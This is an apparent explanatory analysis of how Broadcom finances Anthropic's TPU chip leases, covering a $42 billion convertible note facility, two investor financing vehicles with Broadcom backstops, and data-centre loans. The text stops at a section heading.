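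Parekh cites an estimate that leasing enough chips for River Bend from a cloud provider would cost roughly $200 million a month. Idle chips there might cost Anthropic a similar amount. The lost sales would be larger. Investors and analysts estimate them at $1.3 billion or more a month, assuming every chip serves customers. That looks too high for Anthropic as a whole, because it expected to spend more than twice as much on training its models as on serving them in 2026. Tan's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt implies lost sales of about $600 million a month for a site of River Bend's size, which is three times the estimated rent.

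If rent starts when the chips arrive and the building is late, Anthropic could end up borrowing from Broadcom to pay rent on Broadcom's chips before it can turn them on.

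## What has Broadcom agreed to lend, and on what terms?

Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt, in the form of notes, in place of chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, and Broadcom could receive Anthropic shares instead of repayment. Anthropic had issued none of the notes by 2 August 2026 and did not expect to issue any before its IPO.

Reuters reported the outline of the terms on 1 October, in a story that KSL carried. On 26 October, Anthropic published the contract, with some passages redacted, among the 33 exhibits to its prospectus. Rijo went through the exhibits that day.

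| Term | What is known | Public since |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | $42 billion | 1 October |
| Effective date | 31 March 2026 | 26 October |
| Use | Rent on leased chips, with no cash for Anthropic | 1 October for the chip lease; 26 October for the ban on cash |
| Interest | 9%, or 13% for notes issued during a breach | 26 October |
| Conversion | Into Anthropic shares, at an unknown price | 1 October |
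| Lender | Broadcom, which can also name a financing partner | 1 October |
| Deposit | Cash in a restricted account since April 2026, amount unknown | 1 October |

### How a note pays the rent

An Anthropic subsidiary leases the chips and owes Broadcom a fee every quarter. To use the facility, Anthropic issues a note for the amount, and Broadcom accepts the note as payment. Anthropic receives no cash from the facility, so it can't use it to pay for salaries, electricity or another supplier's chips.

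Suppose the subsidiary owes $2 billion for one quarter and Anthropic covers all of it with a note. That settles the subsidiary's bill, and Anthropic now owes Broadcom $2 billion. Interest is 9% a year, or 2.25% a quarter. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it in cash, so it earns interest too. Without any repayments, the debt reaches $2.19 billion after a year and about $3.12 billion after five. Five years is the length of the chip lease and is only an example of how long a note might last.

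A note also changes who owes the money. A parent company doesn't normally have to pay a subsidiary's debts unless it has guaranteed them. Anthropic itself is a party to the note agreement, so a note should give Broadcom a claim on the whole company, while an unpaid fee might give it a claim only on the subsidiary. If Anthropic has guaranteed the lease, the difference is small.

If the $125.2 billion lease were spread evenly over five years, rent would be about $6.3 billion a quarter, and the $42 billion facility would cover about 20 months of it. It could cover more months at the start, because the racks arrive in stages and the first bills will be smaller.

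It is less clear how the notes work for chips that Broadcom no longer leases out itself. In June, Broadcom arranged for an investor partner to take over some of its agreements to buy AI racks, along with the leases on them. The new owner has to repay its own lenders in cash, so it would have little use for a note. Broadcom might pay Anthropic's rent and take a note in return, or the facility might apply only to equipment that Broadcom still leases to Anthropic directly. Rijo describes the fees as owed to Broadcom, which fits direct leases better, but Reuters compared the facility with the whole $125.2 billion. Each note would cost Broadcom cash immediately if it has to pay the new owners, but would only delay its income if it is the landlord.

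### Why 9% is a high rate

Anthropic's notes carry 9% interest, or about 9.3% a year with compounding, which is high for convertible notes. Large listed companies often pay less than 3%, because lenders accept low interest in exchange for a chance to profit from the shares. Even the debt funding TeraWulf's construction at Lake Mariner costs 7.75%.

The most likely reason is that Anthropic was still a private company in March. Broadcom couldn't easily have sold the shares it got by converting its notes, so the right to convert was worth less. The conversion price may also be so high that Broadcom doesn't expect to convert. Or Broadcom may have wanted a rate that would discourage Anthropic from borrowing unless it had to.

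Anthropic's shares now trade on Nasdaq, which makes the right to convert more valuable to Broadcom. If the other terms haven't changed, the notes are now a more expensive way for Anthropic to borrow than they were in March.

### What happens after a default

Anthropic's rent is normally due quarterly. According to KSL, the company warned in its prospectus that certain payment or performance defaults could make a substantial part of its lease obligations due immediately, which lawyers call acceleration. A payment default is a missed payment. A performance default usually means breaking another promise in the contract, such as a duty to insure the equipment. Poor sales don't normally count as a performance default, although Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's use of the new capacity depends on its commercial performance.

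The same defaults would limit how much of the rent Anthropic could cover with notes. If the rent were the same every year and Anthropic defaulted after paying the first year's, about $100 billion of the lease would remain. If all of that came due, a fully available facility would cover at most $42 billion. Anthropic would have to find the other $58 billion elsewhere, or more if the facility were partly closed. This is a worst case, because the warning concerned a substantial part of the rent, not all of it. The chips' owner could also take them back and lease them to someone else, which might reduce what Anthropic owed.

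The facility probably wouldn't close completely. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, takes the warning to mean that Anthropic could still make limited use of it. Under the contract, notes issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest. At that rate, a $2 billion note would grow to about $3.8 billion in five years. The rate seems to depend on when Anthropic issues the note, so notes issued before a Breach Period would stay at 9%. It is unclear whether every default that accelerates the rent also starts a Breach Period.

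These terms make the facility more useful for small problems than for large ones. Anthropic could use it to get through a weak quarter, or to pay for chips before the building for them is ready. In a crisis, it could borrow less, and at a higher rate, just as its rent jumped.

### The deposit and the financing partner

Broadcom already has some protection from the cash that Anthropic put into a restricted account in April 2026. Anthropic can't spend that money while it is in the account, and may have to add more in certain circumstances.

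Reuters didn't report the size of the deposit or what would oblige Anthropic to increase it. Both affect how much the facility is worth to Anthropic. If the deposit were $5 billion, borrowing the full $42 billion would give Anthropic only $37 billion more to spend. Lenders also usually demand more cash when a borrower is already short of money, which is when Anthropic would find it hardest to provide.

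Anthropic paid a deposit months before it expected to borrow anything, probably because Broadcom had to order wafers and memory long before the first rent payment. If Anthropic had pulled out, Broadcom would have been left with chips made for one customer, or with orders it couldn't cancel. The deposit would have covered part of that loss.

Broadcom can also designate a financing partner. The reports don't name one or describe its role in detail, but the partner would presumably buy some of the notes in Broadcom's place. Broadcom could then keep the chip sales while passing on some of the risk that Anthropic doesn't repay. The obvious candidates are investment firms such as Apollo and Blackstone, which already finance Anthropic's chips.

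A change of lender could help or hurt Anthropic. Broadcom wants to sell it more chips, so it has a reason to be patient about a late payment. An investment fund that only held the notes would have less reason to wait. But a fund would have no stake in what Anthropic pays for chips, so a dispute over hardware would be less likely to spread to the debt.

### What Broadcom would get by converting

If Broadcom exchanged its notes for shares, the debt would disappear, and Anthropic would in effect have paid that part of its rent in stock. The number of shares depends on the conversion price, the amount of debt Broadcom gives up for each share. That price isn't known, so any calculation has to assume one.

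If we assume for simplicity that the notes convert at the IPO price of $83 a share, $42 billion of notes would become about 506 million shares. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at that price, which implies roughly 18.1 billion shares. Broadcom's new shares would equal 2.8% of the existing shares, or 2.7% of the total after conversion. A shareholder who owned 1% of Anthropic before the conversion would own about 0.97% afterwards.

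The table shows how the result changes with other prices. The lowest, $55, is roughly what a share was worth at the $965 billion valuation of May 2026. The highest, $108, is 30% above the IPO price, a common premium for convertible notes from listed companies. The last column assumes that Anthropic borrowed the full amount on the first day, that interest built up for five years, and that the interest converts too.

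| Assumed conversion price | Shares for $42 billion | Share of Anthropic | Share of Anthropic with five years' interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55 | 764 million | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| $83 | 506 million | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| $108 | 389 million | 2.1% | 3.2% |

The last column is an upper limit, because Anthropic can borrow only as rent comes due. According to Rijo, Amazon has capped its own holding in Anthropic at 12%, and all of these stakes are well below that.

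A low conversion price could still be expensive for other shareholders. If Broadcom could convert at $83 while the shares traded at $100, it would receive stock worth $50.6 billion for $42 billion of debt. The extra $8.6 billion would come from Anthropic's other shareholders. If the shares traded below $83, Broadcom would do better to keep the notes and wait for repayment, assuming that the choice is Broadcom's. In most convertible notes the lender decides, but some convert automatically when a set event occurs, such as an IPO. Anthropic expected to have no notes outstanding at its IPO, so a clause triggered by the IPO would have had nothing to convert.

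Broadcom would gain little control over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes non-voting Class N shares, held mainly by strategic business partners. Broadcom would probably receive these, although the contract may provide for voting Class A shares instead. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, so Broadcom could still sell them to ordinary investors.

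Even voting shares would give Broadcom limited influence. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many ordinary shares there are, and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board. If Broadcom ever pressures Anthropic, it will more likely do so as a supplier or creditor than as a shareholder.

### When the agreement became public

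Broadcom and Anthropic made the loan agreement about six months before the October reports. The copy that Anthropic filed is an "Execution Version", meaning the final text for signature, with an effective date of 31 March. Companies sometimes sign a contract after its effective date, but any gap here was probably short, since Anthropic paid the deposit in April and announced the April agreement for TPU capacity six days after the effective date.

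Broadcom's shareholders learned about its financing for Anthropic in pieces. In its quarterly report in June, Broadcom disclosed that it had guaranteed lease payments, but it referred only to "a customer", and it didn't name the customer in its 10 September report either. In August, as Dina recalls, Bloomberg reported that Broadcom was trying to raise more than $60 billion of debt to pay for Anthropic's chips. That deal was separate from the notes, so even a careful reader of the news might not have known about them.

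Reuters then named Anthropic as the borrower but did not report the interest rate, maturity date or conversion price. Investors learned the interest rate only when Anthropic published the contract, a little over three weeks before the shares began trading.

Anthropic withheld several conversion prices from the exhibits under a US securities rule that lets companies black out contract terms they treat as confidential and consider immaterial to investors. Broadcom's price may be among them, but the exhibits also include financing agreements with Google and Amazon, so the withheld prices could be theirs. If Anthropic did withhold Broadcom's price, it must have judged it immaterial, which would be questionable because the price could move Broadcom's stake in Anthropic from 2% to 4%.

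Anthropic also withheld the price of each pod, a large group of TPUs that work together as one machine. The price of the chips helps determine the rent, which determines how quickly Anthropic could use up the $42 billion loan.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has issued any notes since it listed on 19 November. It had little need to at first, because the IPO had just raised tens of billions of dollars in cash and the notes cost 9%. A listed company generally has to report a large new debt within four business days, so a big first note should soon become public. The notes could also appear in Broadcom's next annual report, which it normally publishes in December.

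### Broadcom as both supplier and lender

Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's two roles create "potential conflicts of interest", which might affect Anthropic's access to the computing power it needs. It also warned that Broadcom's decisions about prices and hardware could limit how much computing power Anthropic can obtain. Neither company commented to Reuters.

Broadcom's interests differ most clearly from an ordinary lender's on price. A lender with no other interest in the deal would want Anthropic to get its chips cheaply, leaving more money for repayment, but Broadcom earns more if the chips are expensive. If a higher chip price raises Anthropic's rent, Anthropic may also have to borrow more from Broadcom to pay it, at 9% interest. The $42 billion ceiling on the loan limits how much Broadcom can gain this way, as does the possibility that Anthropic will buy from Amazon or Nvidia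 instead.

A dispute over quality could be harder to manage. If a batch of racks arrived late or didn't work properly, a tenant might hold back some rent until the landlord fixed the problem. If Anthropic did so, it would risk a payment default, which could make the rest of the rent due early and restrict its access to the notes. Broadcom might never use this power, but both sides would know about it when they negotiated.

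Broadcom also makes chips for Google and OpenAI, and all three customers want more than it can supply. The loan probably helps Anthropic compete for that supply. If Broadcom held billions of dollars of Anthropic's notes, it would have a strong reason to deliver Anthropic's chips, because Anthropic needs them to earn the money for repayment. Google and OpenAI might then be more likely than Anthropic to face shortages.

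Other suppliers have similar conflicts, on a smaller scale. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, so Broadcom accounts for more than half of the total. Google and Amazon release their money when Anthropic reaches milestones, and Google can tie some of it to revenue targets. Broadcom's loan depends on Anthropic having rent to pay, so Broadcom lends most when Anthropic is leasing a lot of chips, whether or not those chips are bringing in much revenue yet.

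Broadcom's main gain is chip sales. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Broadcom had to follow Nvidia's example. Broadcom would also earn interest, about $3.9 billion in the first year if Anthropic borrowed all $42 billion at once, although it would have to wait for the cash. If the conversion price is low enough, Broadcom would also share in any rise in Anthropic's stock.

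Broadcom's shares rose 3% on 26 October, but this is weak evidence that investors like the notes. The $42 billion had been public for more than three weeks, and Broadcom also announced the new $63 billion vehicle that day.

The loan is large for Broadcom but not ruinous. Broadcom (2026) reported free cash flow of $13.7 billion for the quarter that ended on 2 August. Free cash flow is the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment, and at that rate $42 billion is about nine months' worth. Anthropic would also borrow the money gradually, as rent came due, while Broadcom's sales were growing.

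If Anthropic failed to repay, Broadcom might lose less than the face value of the notes. By accepting notes in place of rent, Broadcom would have spent only what the equipment cost it, whereas a bank making the same loan would have paid out the full $42 billion. In the quarter to 3 May, Broadcom's semiconductor business made an operating profit of 62 cents on each dollar of sales, before some company-wide costs such as staff share awards. At that margin, chips sold for $42 billion would cost Broadcom about $16 billion. The real cost would be higher, because full racks include memory and other parts that Broadcom has to buy. If Broadcom has to pay rent in cash to the new owners of the racks, it could lose the full $42 billion.

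The more serious risk for Broadcom is that it would lose future chip orders at the same time as the notes lost value, which would probably happen if Anthropic couldn't pay its rent. The right to convert the notes wouldn't help, because Anthropic's shares would have fallen too. Broadcom's five largest end customers already accounted for about 45% of its revenue in the quarter to May, and it warned investors that losing any of them could do serious harm. Robert Leitao, managing partner of Rothschild & Co, told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all this financing. He presumably meant Anthropic and OpenAI, and Broadcom designs chips for both.

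A default could also require Broadcom to pay the lenders to the financing vehicles, and the amount it has promised them may exceed the amount of the notes.

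## Who else pays for the chips, and what has Broadcom guaranteed?

Outside investors have promised most of the money for Anthropic's TPUs so far. In June 2026 they committed $34.5 billion to a financing vehicle, and in October another group committed $63 billion to a second one. If Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for too little, Broadcom has promised to cover up to $29 billion of the loss on the first vehicle and about $43.5 billion on the second.

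### The $125.2 billion lease

Broadcom was probably the lessor when Anthropic signed its five-year, $125.2 billion TPU lease. Rijo reads the contract to mean that the rent payable with the convertible notes is owed to Broadcom. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, also reads the prospectus as making Broadcom the lessor.

Payments probably start in 2027, when the first chips under the April agreement arrive. If each rack has its own five-year term, Anthropic will make the last payments in 2032 or later.

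The lease probably covers about 3.5 gigawatts, the amount that Broadcom announced in April. The June vehicle needed about $35 billion for slightly more than 1 gigawatt of complete racks, and at that price the lease's $125.2 billion would pay for about 3.6 gigawatts. The lease could cover more, because Anthropic put its agreements with Google and Broadcom at 5 gigawatts when it announced its share sale in May, according to capefearadvisors. That would be about $25 billion per gigawatt, the middle of Hock Tan's price range. But Tan's range covers only what Broadcom sells, and a finished rack also contains parts from other companies.

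The $42 billion note facility could cover 33.5% of the $125.2 billion lease before interest. It would cover a smaller share of the actual rent, which includes interest. If the landlord charges 6% a year, roughly the average on the June vehicle's debt, and Anthropic makes equal payments, total rent would be about $146 billion. The notes could cover 29% of that, or about 17 months of payments, compared with 20 months without interest.

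Anthropic has another TPU commitment, separate from the lease and almost the same size. Zinner reports that Anthropic has agreed to buy more TPU capacity from providers including Google, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices and on how much capacity the providers deliver. It leaves this estimate out of its table of contractual commitments. At the June price, that would buy about 4 gigawatts, less than half of the 10 gigawatts Tan expects in 2028, even if all of it arrived that year.

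### The June vehicle, step by step

The first vehicle is called AI XPV Platform. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone also use that name for their wider partnership. Money moves through the vehicle in five steps:

1. Broadcom hands over two sets of contracts: agreements to buy AI racks, and the leases under which Anthropic will rent them.
2. Investors buy notes from the vehicle, which means that they lend it money. They pay in stages as the racks arrive.
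3. The vehicle pays for the racks and owns them.
4. Anthropic uses the racks in data centres that Fluidstack runs, and pays the vehicle rent for five years.
5. The vehicle uses the rent to pay interest and repay the investors.

The vehicle owes the money on these notes, whereas Anthropic would owe the money on any convertible notes it issued to Broadcom.

The first step is good evidence that Broadcom signs leases directly with Anthropic and looks for outside money afterwards. Apollo was the unnamed investor partner in Broadcom's quarterly report.

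Accounts differ on who sells the racks. Capefearadvisors describes the vehicle as paying Google, which has begun to sell TPU hardware as well as rent it out. Broadcom's report mentions only racks "based on custom AI accelerators designed by us", so the seller could be Google or a manufacturer. Broadcom would earn money from the chips in them in either case.

Epoch AI describes three classes of notes. A small amount of equity, the owners' own money, ranks below them. Press reports put the equity at about $800 million.

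| Class | Amount | Annual interest | Order of repayment | Backstop from Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |
| Equity | About $0.8 billion | None; owners keep what is left | Last | No |

A1 and A2 are the senior debt, and B is the junior debt. If the vehicle runs short of money, its owners take losses first, then the B investors. The owners' equity is only about 2% of the total, so even a modest shortfall would cause losses for the B investors.

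Apollo's funds led the lending, joined by Blackstone and several global banks. Apollo also sponsors the vehicle, holds the equity and buys senior notes, so it has money in both the safest and the riskiest parts of the deal.

The interest rates give a rough estimate of what Broadcom's backstop is worth. B investors receive 2.75 percentage points more than A2 investors, which would add $660 million a year to the interest on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper limit on the backstop's value, because A2 investors are also first in line to be repaid. The 8.5% on the B notes also makes the 9% on Broadcom's convertible notes look less unusual. Independent lenders charged nearly as much to lend against Anthropic's payments without Broadcom's backstop, although they had a claim on the racks and Broadcom would have the right to convert its notes.

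If Treasury yields are about 4%, the average interest rate on all three classes is about 6%. Anthropic would need to pay roughly $2 billion a quarter to repay the full $34.5 billion over five years, or $40 billion in all. That is about $8 billion a year for a gigawatt. Renting chips at River Bend from a cloud provider would cost an estimated $200 million a month, which works out to nearly $10 billion a year per gigawatt, so Anthropic probably saves money by leasing through the vehicle.

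Leasing also spares Anthropic the purchase price. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. Under US accounting rules, though, a company that leases equipment normally records the value of its future rent as a liability once the lease starts. Investors won't find the vehicle's debt on Anthropic's balance sheet, but they should be able to see the rent that repays it.

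### Google's support for the buildings

The June vehicle pays for racks but not the buildings that house them. Five separate project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the Fluidstack data centres, from $1.3 billion at Abernathy to $5.7 billion at Meridian Arc. That comes to about $10.6 billion per gigawatt of computing power, less than a third of what the vehicle borrowed for the chips. The buildings cost more than the amount borrowed because developers also use their own money.

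Each project company repays its lenders out of Fluidstack's rent. Google has promised to protect those lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying, on terms that vary by site. At Lake Mariner in New York, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or pay a lump sum towards the project's debt. In return, the developer, TeraWulf, gave Google the right to acquire some of its shares.

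Google's promise at Lake Mariner takes effect for each building only when its lease begins, so it doesn't protect lenders against construction delays. It covers a default by Fluidstack but not one by Anthropic, though the two defaults would probably happen together because Fluidstack relies on Anthropic's payments to cover the rent.

The lease on a Lake Mariner building lasts at least ten years, twice as long as the lease on the racks. Someone will have to fill the building after the lease on the first TPUs ends. Google is well placed to do that because it runs its own services on TPUs and could use a building designed for them.

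If Anthropic defaulted, Google could end up with the lease on a building while Broadcom controlled the racks inside it. Moving a gigawatt of equipment would be slow and expensive, so both companies would have a reason to leave the racks running and find a new user, possibly Google itself.

### How the June backstop works

Broadcom guarantees Anthropic's lease obligations to the June vehicle. Its exposure grows as racks arrive, shrinks as Anthropic pays rent, and can reach at most $29 billion. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold.

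The $29 billion is a worst case. Capefearadvisors explains that accounting rules require a guarantor to state the most it could pay, without subtracting anything it might recover from the equipment, so the figure assumes that the racks sell for nothing and that nobody else rents them.

Broadcom's June account gives this maximum but no formula for smaller losses. The numbers are consistent with a guarantee that the vehicle will recover at least 85% of what it is owed, since 85% of $34.5 billion is $29.3 billion. Under that formula, Broadcom would pay the difference between 85% of the outstanding amount and the price of the racks.

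Suppose Anthropic defaults when the vehicle still owes investors $30 billion, and the racks sell for $15 billion:

- 85% of $30 billion is $25.5 billion.
- Broadcom pays $25.5 billion − $15 billion = $10.5 billion.
- Investors lose the remaining $4.5 billion.

Epoch AI describes the backstop differently, saying that Broadcom covers whatever the A1 and A2 investors are still owed after the sale, up to the $29 billion maximum. The two descriptions lead to almost the same result, because the senior notes make up 87% of the vehicle's debt and a promise to cover 85% of all the debt nearly covers them.

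In the example, senior investors would hold about $26.1 billion of the $30 billion, assuming the vehicle had repaid each class in proportion. Under Epoch AI's version, Broadcom would pay $11.1 billion, which would cover their losses in full. It would pay $10.5 billion under the 85% formula, leaving them with a loss of about $0.6 billion. The B investors would lose their full $3.9 billion in both cases.

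The formula can't apply to the senior notes alone, because the maximum would then be 85% of $30 billion, or $25.5 billion, well below the figure Broadcom reported. So it is reasonable to say that Broadcom protects the senior investors, but "covers the whole shortfall" may slightly overstate what it has promised.

How much Broadcom would pay depends mainly on how fast the racks lose value. The table below uses the 85% formula. It assumes that the vehicle borrows everything on the first day, Anthropic makes equal payments at 6% interest, and the racks are worth $35 billion when new.

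| Default after | Debt left | Broadcom pays if racks lose 30% of their value a year | Broadcom pays if racks lose 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $28.4 billion | Nothing | $6.6 billion |
| 2 years | $21.9 billion | $1.5 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 3 years | $15.0 billion | $0.8 billion | $8.4 billion |
| 4 years | $7.7 billion | Nothing | $4.4 billion |

Even if the chips lose value quickly, Broadcom's cost stays well below $29 billion. But a forced sale might bring in less than these rates imply. Few companies have the software and engineers to run a gigawatt of TPUs, so Broadcom might find only one or two serious buyers, who would know that it had to sell.

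Taking over the lease could be cheaper for Broadcom, because it would pay the rent gradually instead of a large sum at once and could look for another customer in the meantime. This would work best if demand for computing was still strong when Anthropic failed. If Anthropic failed because demand had collapsed, the racks would be hard to rent even at a low price.

### The October vehicle

Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley are behind the $63 billion vehicle, which will buy networking equipment as well as AI chips from Broadcom.

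The debt has two layers. First-lien lenders have the first claim on the equipment if the vehicle fails, and second-lien lenders get what is left. The three banks are the first lien's arrangers, according to the joint announcement on Broadcom's website. Arrangers often find other investors to lend much of the money. Blackstone alone is providing the committed part of the second lien. The companies didn't give the size of each layer, but two people familiar with the deal told Reuters that the first lien was about $43.5 billion, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. That leaves about $19.5 billion for the second.

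News of the deal emerged over two months, and the amounts changed along the way:

- On 20 August, Bloomberg reported that Broadcom was seeking more than $60 billion for Anthropic and other companies. The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips* gives $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt and roughly $30 billion of junior debt, so the total could have reached $100 billion. Apollo and Blackstone were both in talks to take part.
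- On 2 October, The American Bazaar's *Broadcom lines up $60B financing package to fund AI chips* (2026) again described the money as being for Anthropic and other companies.
- On 6 October, a headline on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn put the senior debt at $42 billion and the junior debt at $18 billion. The junior part was to wait for Anthropic's IPO. Two days later, another headline reported that Broadcom planned to raise $30 billion for OpenAI.
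- On 26 October, the companies announced $63 billion for Anthropic alone.

These reports almost certainly describe the same deal at different stages. 杨's *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底* notes that Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley were already in the group raising $60 billion in early October. Broadcom probably split its August plan in two, since $60 billion for Anthropic and $30 billion for OpenAI add up to $90 billion, the low end of the range Bloomberg reported.

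The $42 billion of senior debt in the early October plan is unrelated to the $42 billion note facility. Banks and other investors would provide the senior debt by lending to the vehicle, not to Anthropic.

Apollo, which led the June deal, isn't among the four firms in the October announcement, though it might still buy some of the debt from the banks. Blackstone took the larger risk this time, and committed before Anthropic had sold shares to the public. If other investors wanted to see the IPO first, as the 6 October headline suggests, Blackstone's promise meant Broadcom didn't have to wait for them.

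### What Broadcom promised in October

Broadcom's residual value support for the October vehicle equals the first lien, so its maximum payment should be about $43.5 billion, if the Reuters figure is right. The support doesn't cover Blackstone's second lien. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Broadcom agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults, which could be misread as a guarantee of the full amount.

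For example, suppose Anthropic defaults while the vehicle owes the full $63 billion, and the equipment sells for $30 billion. The first-lien lenders receive all $30 billion and are still owed $13.5 billion. If the support covers that gap in full, Broadcom pays it, and the second-lien lenders lose all $19.5 billion. If the equipment sells for $50 billion instead, Broadcom pays nothing and the second-lien lenders recover $6.5 billion.

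Broadcom promised more money in October than in June, but for a smaller share of the debt. Its promise covers at most 69% of the October vehicle's borrowing, compared with 84% of the June vehicle's. Investors without Broadcom's support are risking almost $20 billion, up from about $5 billion. Anthropic's rapid growth between the two deals may have made them more confident. They may also be earning much higher interest, but the companies didn't announce the rates.

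Broadcom treated the promise as a significant obligation of its own. On 27 October it filed a notice with the US Securities and Exchange Commission under the item for new debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, according to a machine-written summary, AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026).

### Is the October vehicle Anthropic's landlord?

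The October vehicle is probably the lessor for about half of the $125.2 billion lease, but the companies haven't confirmed this. In their announcement, they linked the vehicle to the "strategic compute capacity agreement previously announced by Broadcom", presumably the April agreement for chips from 2027, but didn't mention the $125.2 billion.

The vehicle can't have been the original landlord for the whole lease. The companies described it as newly formed on 26 October, but Reuters had reported the lease on 1 October. It is also too small, with only $63 billion to spend. The $125.2 billion excludes interest, so it should be close to the cost of the equipment.

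For the June deal, Broadcom first signed leases with Anthropic, then passed some of them to a vehicle once investors were ready to pay for the racks. If it did the same in October, the new vehicle has taken over about half of the lease (63 ÷ 125.2 = 50%), and Broadcom is still the landlord for the rest.

On this reading, equipment worth about $62 billion still needs an outside buyer. If the $125.2 billion also included the June racks, both vehicles would count toward it and the gap would shrink to about $28 billion, but the racks are probably separate. CRN links them to the 1 gigawatt Anthropic is installing in 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that the 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 are in addition to that.

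Broadcom has good reason to transfer the remaining leases. At the start of May, it had binding commitments to buy $128.1 billion of goods and services, mostly inventory, with nearly all of it due in fiscal 2027 and 2028. It has to pay its suppliers whether or not Anthropic has started paying rent. When a financing vehicle buys the equipment, Broadcom gets its money up front instead of waiting for five years of rent.

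### How far the money goes towards 20 gigawatts

The June vehicle paid for the first of the more than 20 gigawatts that Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance through 2028. That money pays for racks, although SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (2026) describes it as support for data-centre construction.

The companies didn't say how many gigawatts the October vehicle would buy. At the June price, $63 billion pays for about 1.8 gigawatts. At Tan's range of $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, it pays for 2.1 to 3.2 gigawatts. Tan's range may be the better guide because the vehicle is buying Broadcom's chips and networking equipment, not necessarily complete racks.

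The two vehicles together have therefore financed roughly 3 to 4 gigawatts, or 14% to 21% of the 20-gigawatt target. This counts the October vehicle towards the target, although the companies didn't describe it as part of the AI XPV partnership. The planned $30 billion for OpenAI would add 1 to 1.5 gigawatts.

The rest would cost about $320 billion to $590 billion at the same range of prices. At the June price, Broadcom and its partners would need nine more deals as large as October's by the end of 2028, or about one every three months. This pace is possible, since the first two deals came less than five months apart and the second was nearly twice as large. But each deal has relied on Broadcom's credit. The rating agency Moody's described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that its risk would grow if it did several of these deals in a short time.

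Anthropic could run short of money before 2028. Tan expects Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 6 gigawatts by the end of fiscal 2027, and the two vehicles cover only about half to two-thirds of that. Google might finance some of the difference, and Anthropic could use cash from its IPO. Broadcom could also keep more of the leases itself and accept notes for the rent, an arrangement that the note facility seems to fit best.

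### Who pays, who owns and who owes

The amounts in the table overlap, so adding them up would count some chips more than once. The October vehicle is probably buying equipment that the $125.2 billion lease already covers, and proceeds from the convertible notes would go toward rent under that lease.

| Layer | Who supplies the money | Who owns the equipment | Who owes what | What Broadcom has promised |
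|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU lease, $125.2 billion | Broadcom, until a vehicle takes over | Probably Broadcom at first, then a vehicle | An Anthropic subsidiary owes rent | To supply the chips |
| Note facility, up to $42 billion | Broadcom or a financing partner | Does not apply | Anthropic would owe the amount of each note, plus interest | To accept notes as rent |
| June vehicle, $34.5 billion | Apollo's funds, Blackstone, banks and other investors | AI XPV Platform | Anthropic owes rent to the vehicle, which owes its investors | Up to $29 billion after a default |
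| October vehicle, $63 billion | First-lien lenders found by three banks; Blackstone for the committed second lien | The new vehicle | Anthropic owes rent to the vehicle, which owes its lenders | Support equal to the first lien, about $43.5 billion |
| Five Fluidstack data centres, $15.2 billion | Institutional investors | The project companies own the buildings | Anthropic owes Fluidstack, which owes rent to the project companies | Nothing; Google supports Fluidstack's rent |

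## What would make Anthropic Broadcom's largest customer in 2027?

Anthropic would probably become Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer if it bought about $38 billion of products in fiscal 2027, a third of the AI revenue Broadcom forecasts. At the prices Hock Tan gave, $38 billion would buy less than 2 gigawatts, although he expects Anthropic to deploy 5.

### What Tan forecast

On the September call, Tan said Anthropic was "on track to become our largest XPU customer in 2027" and would keep that position in 2028 (*Broadcom Inc. Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). He didn't say who would be the largest customer of the whole company. Broadcom's AI revenue also includes networking chips, which connect the processors in a data centre, and some buyers of those don't use its XPUs. Outside AI, Broadcom sells other chips and business software.

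Reporters widened the claim when they covered the loan a month later. The Reuters story on KSL says Anthropic will become the largest customer in Broadcom's "chip design business", and later calls it the "largest compute customer". Dina also uses "compute customer", while Haranas (2026), in *VMware Partner*, uses "largest chip customer". The Austrian news agency APA dropped the qualifier. Its story in trend, *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chip-Anmietung* (2026), calls Anthropic Broadcom's largest customer and presents this as a result of the loan. But Tan based his forecast on chip deliveries, and made it before Anthropic had borrowed anything.

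The broader claim is probably still true. Broadcom's forecast for the quarter to early November implies annual revenue of about $35 billion from software and about $17 billion from non-AI chips, so no customer of either business alone could spend $38 billion. Only another AI customer could overtake Anthropic, most likely Google, which buys networking chips as well as TPUs.

### Where the one-third estimate comes from

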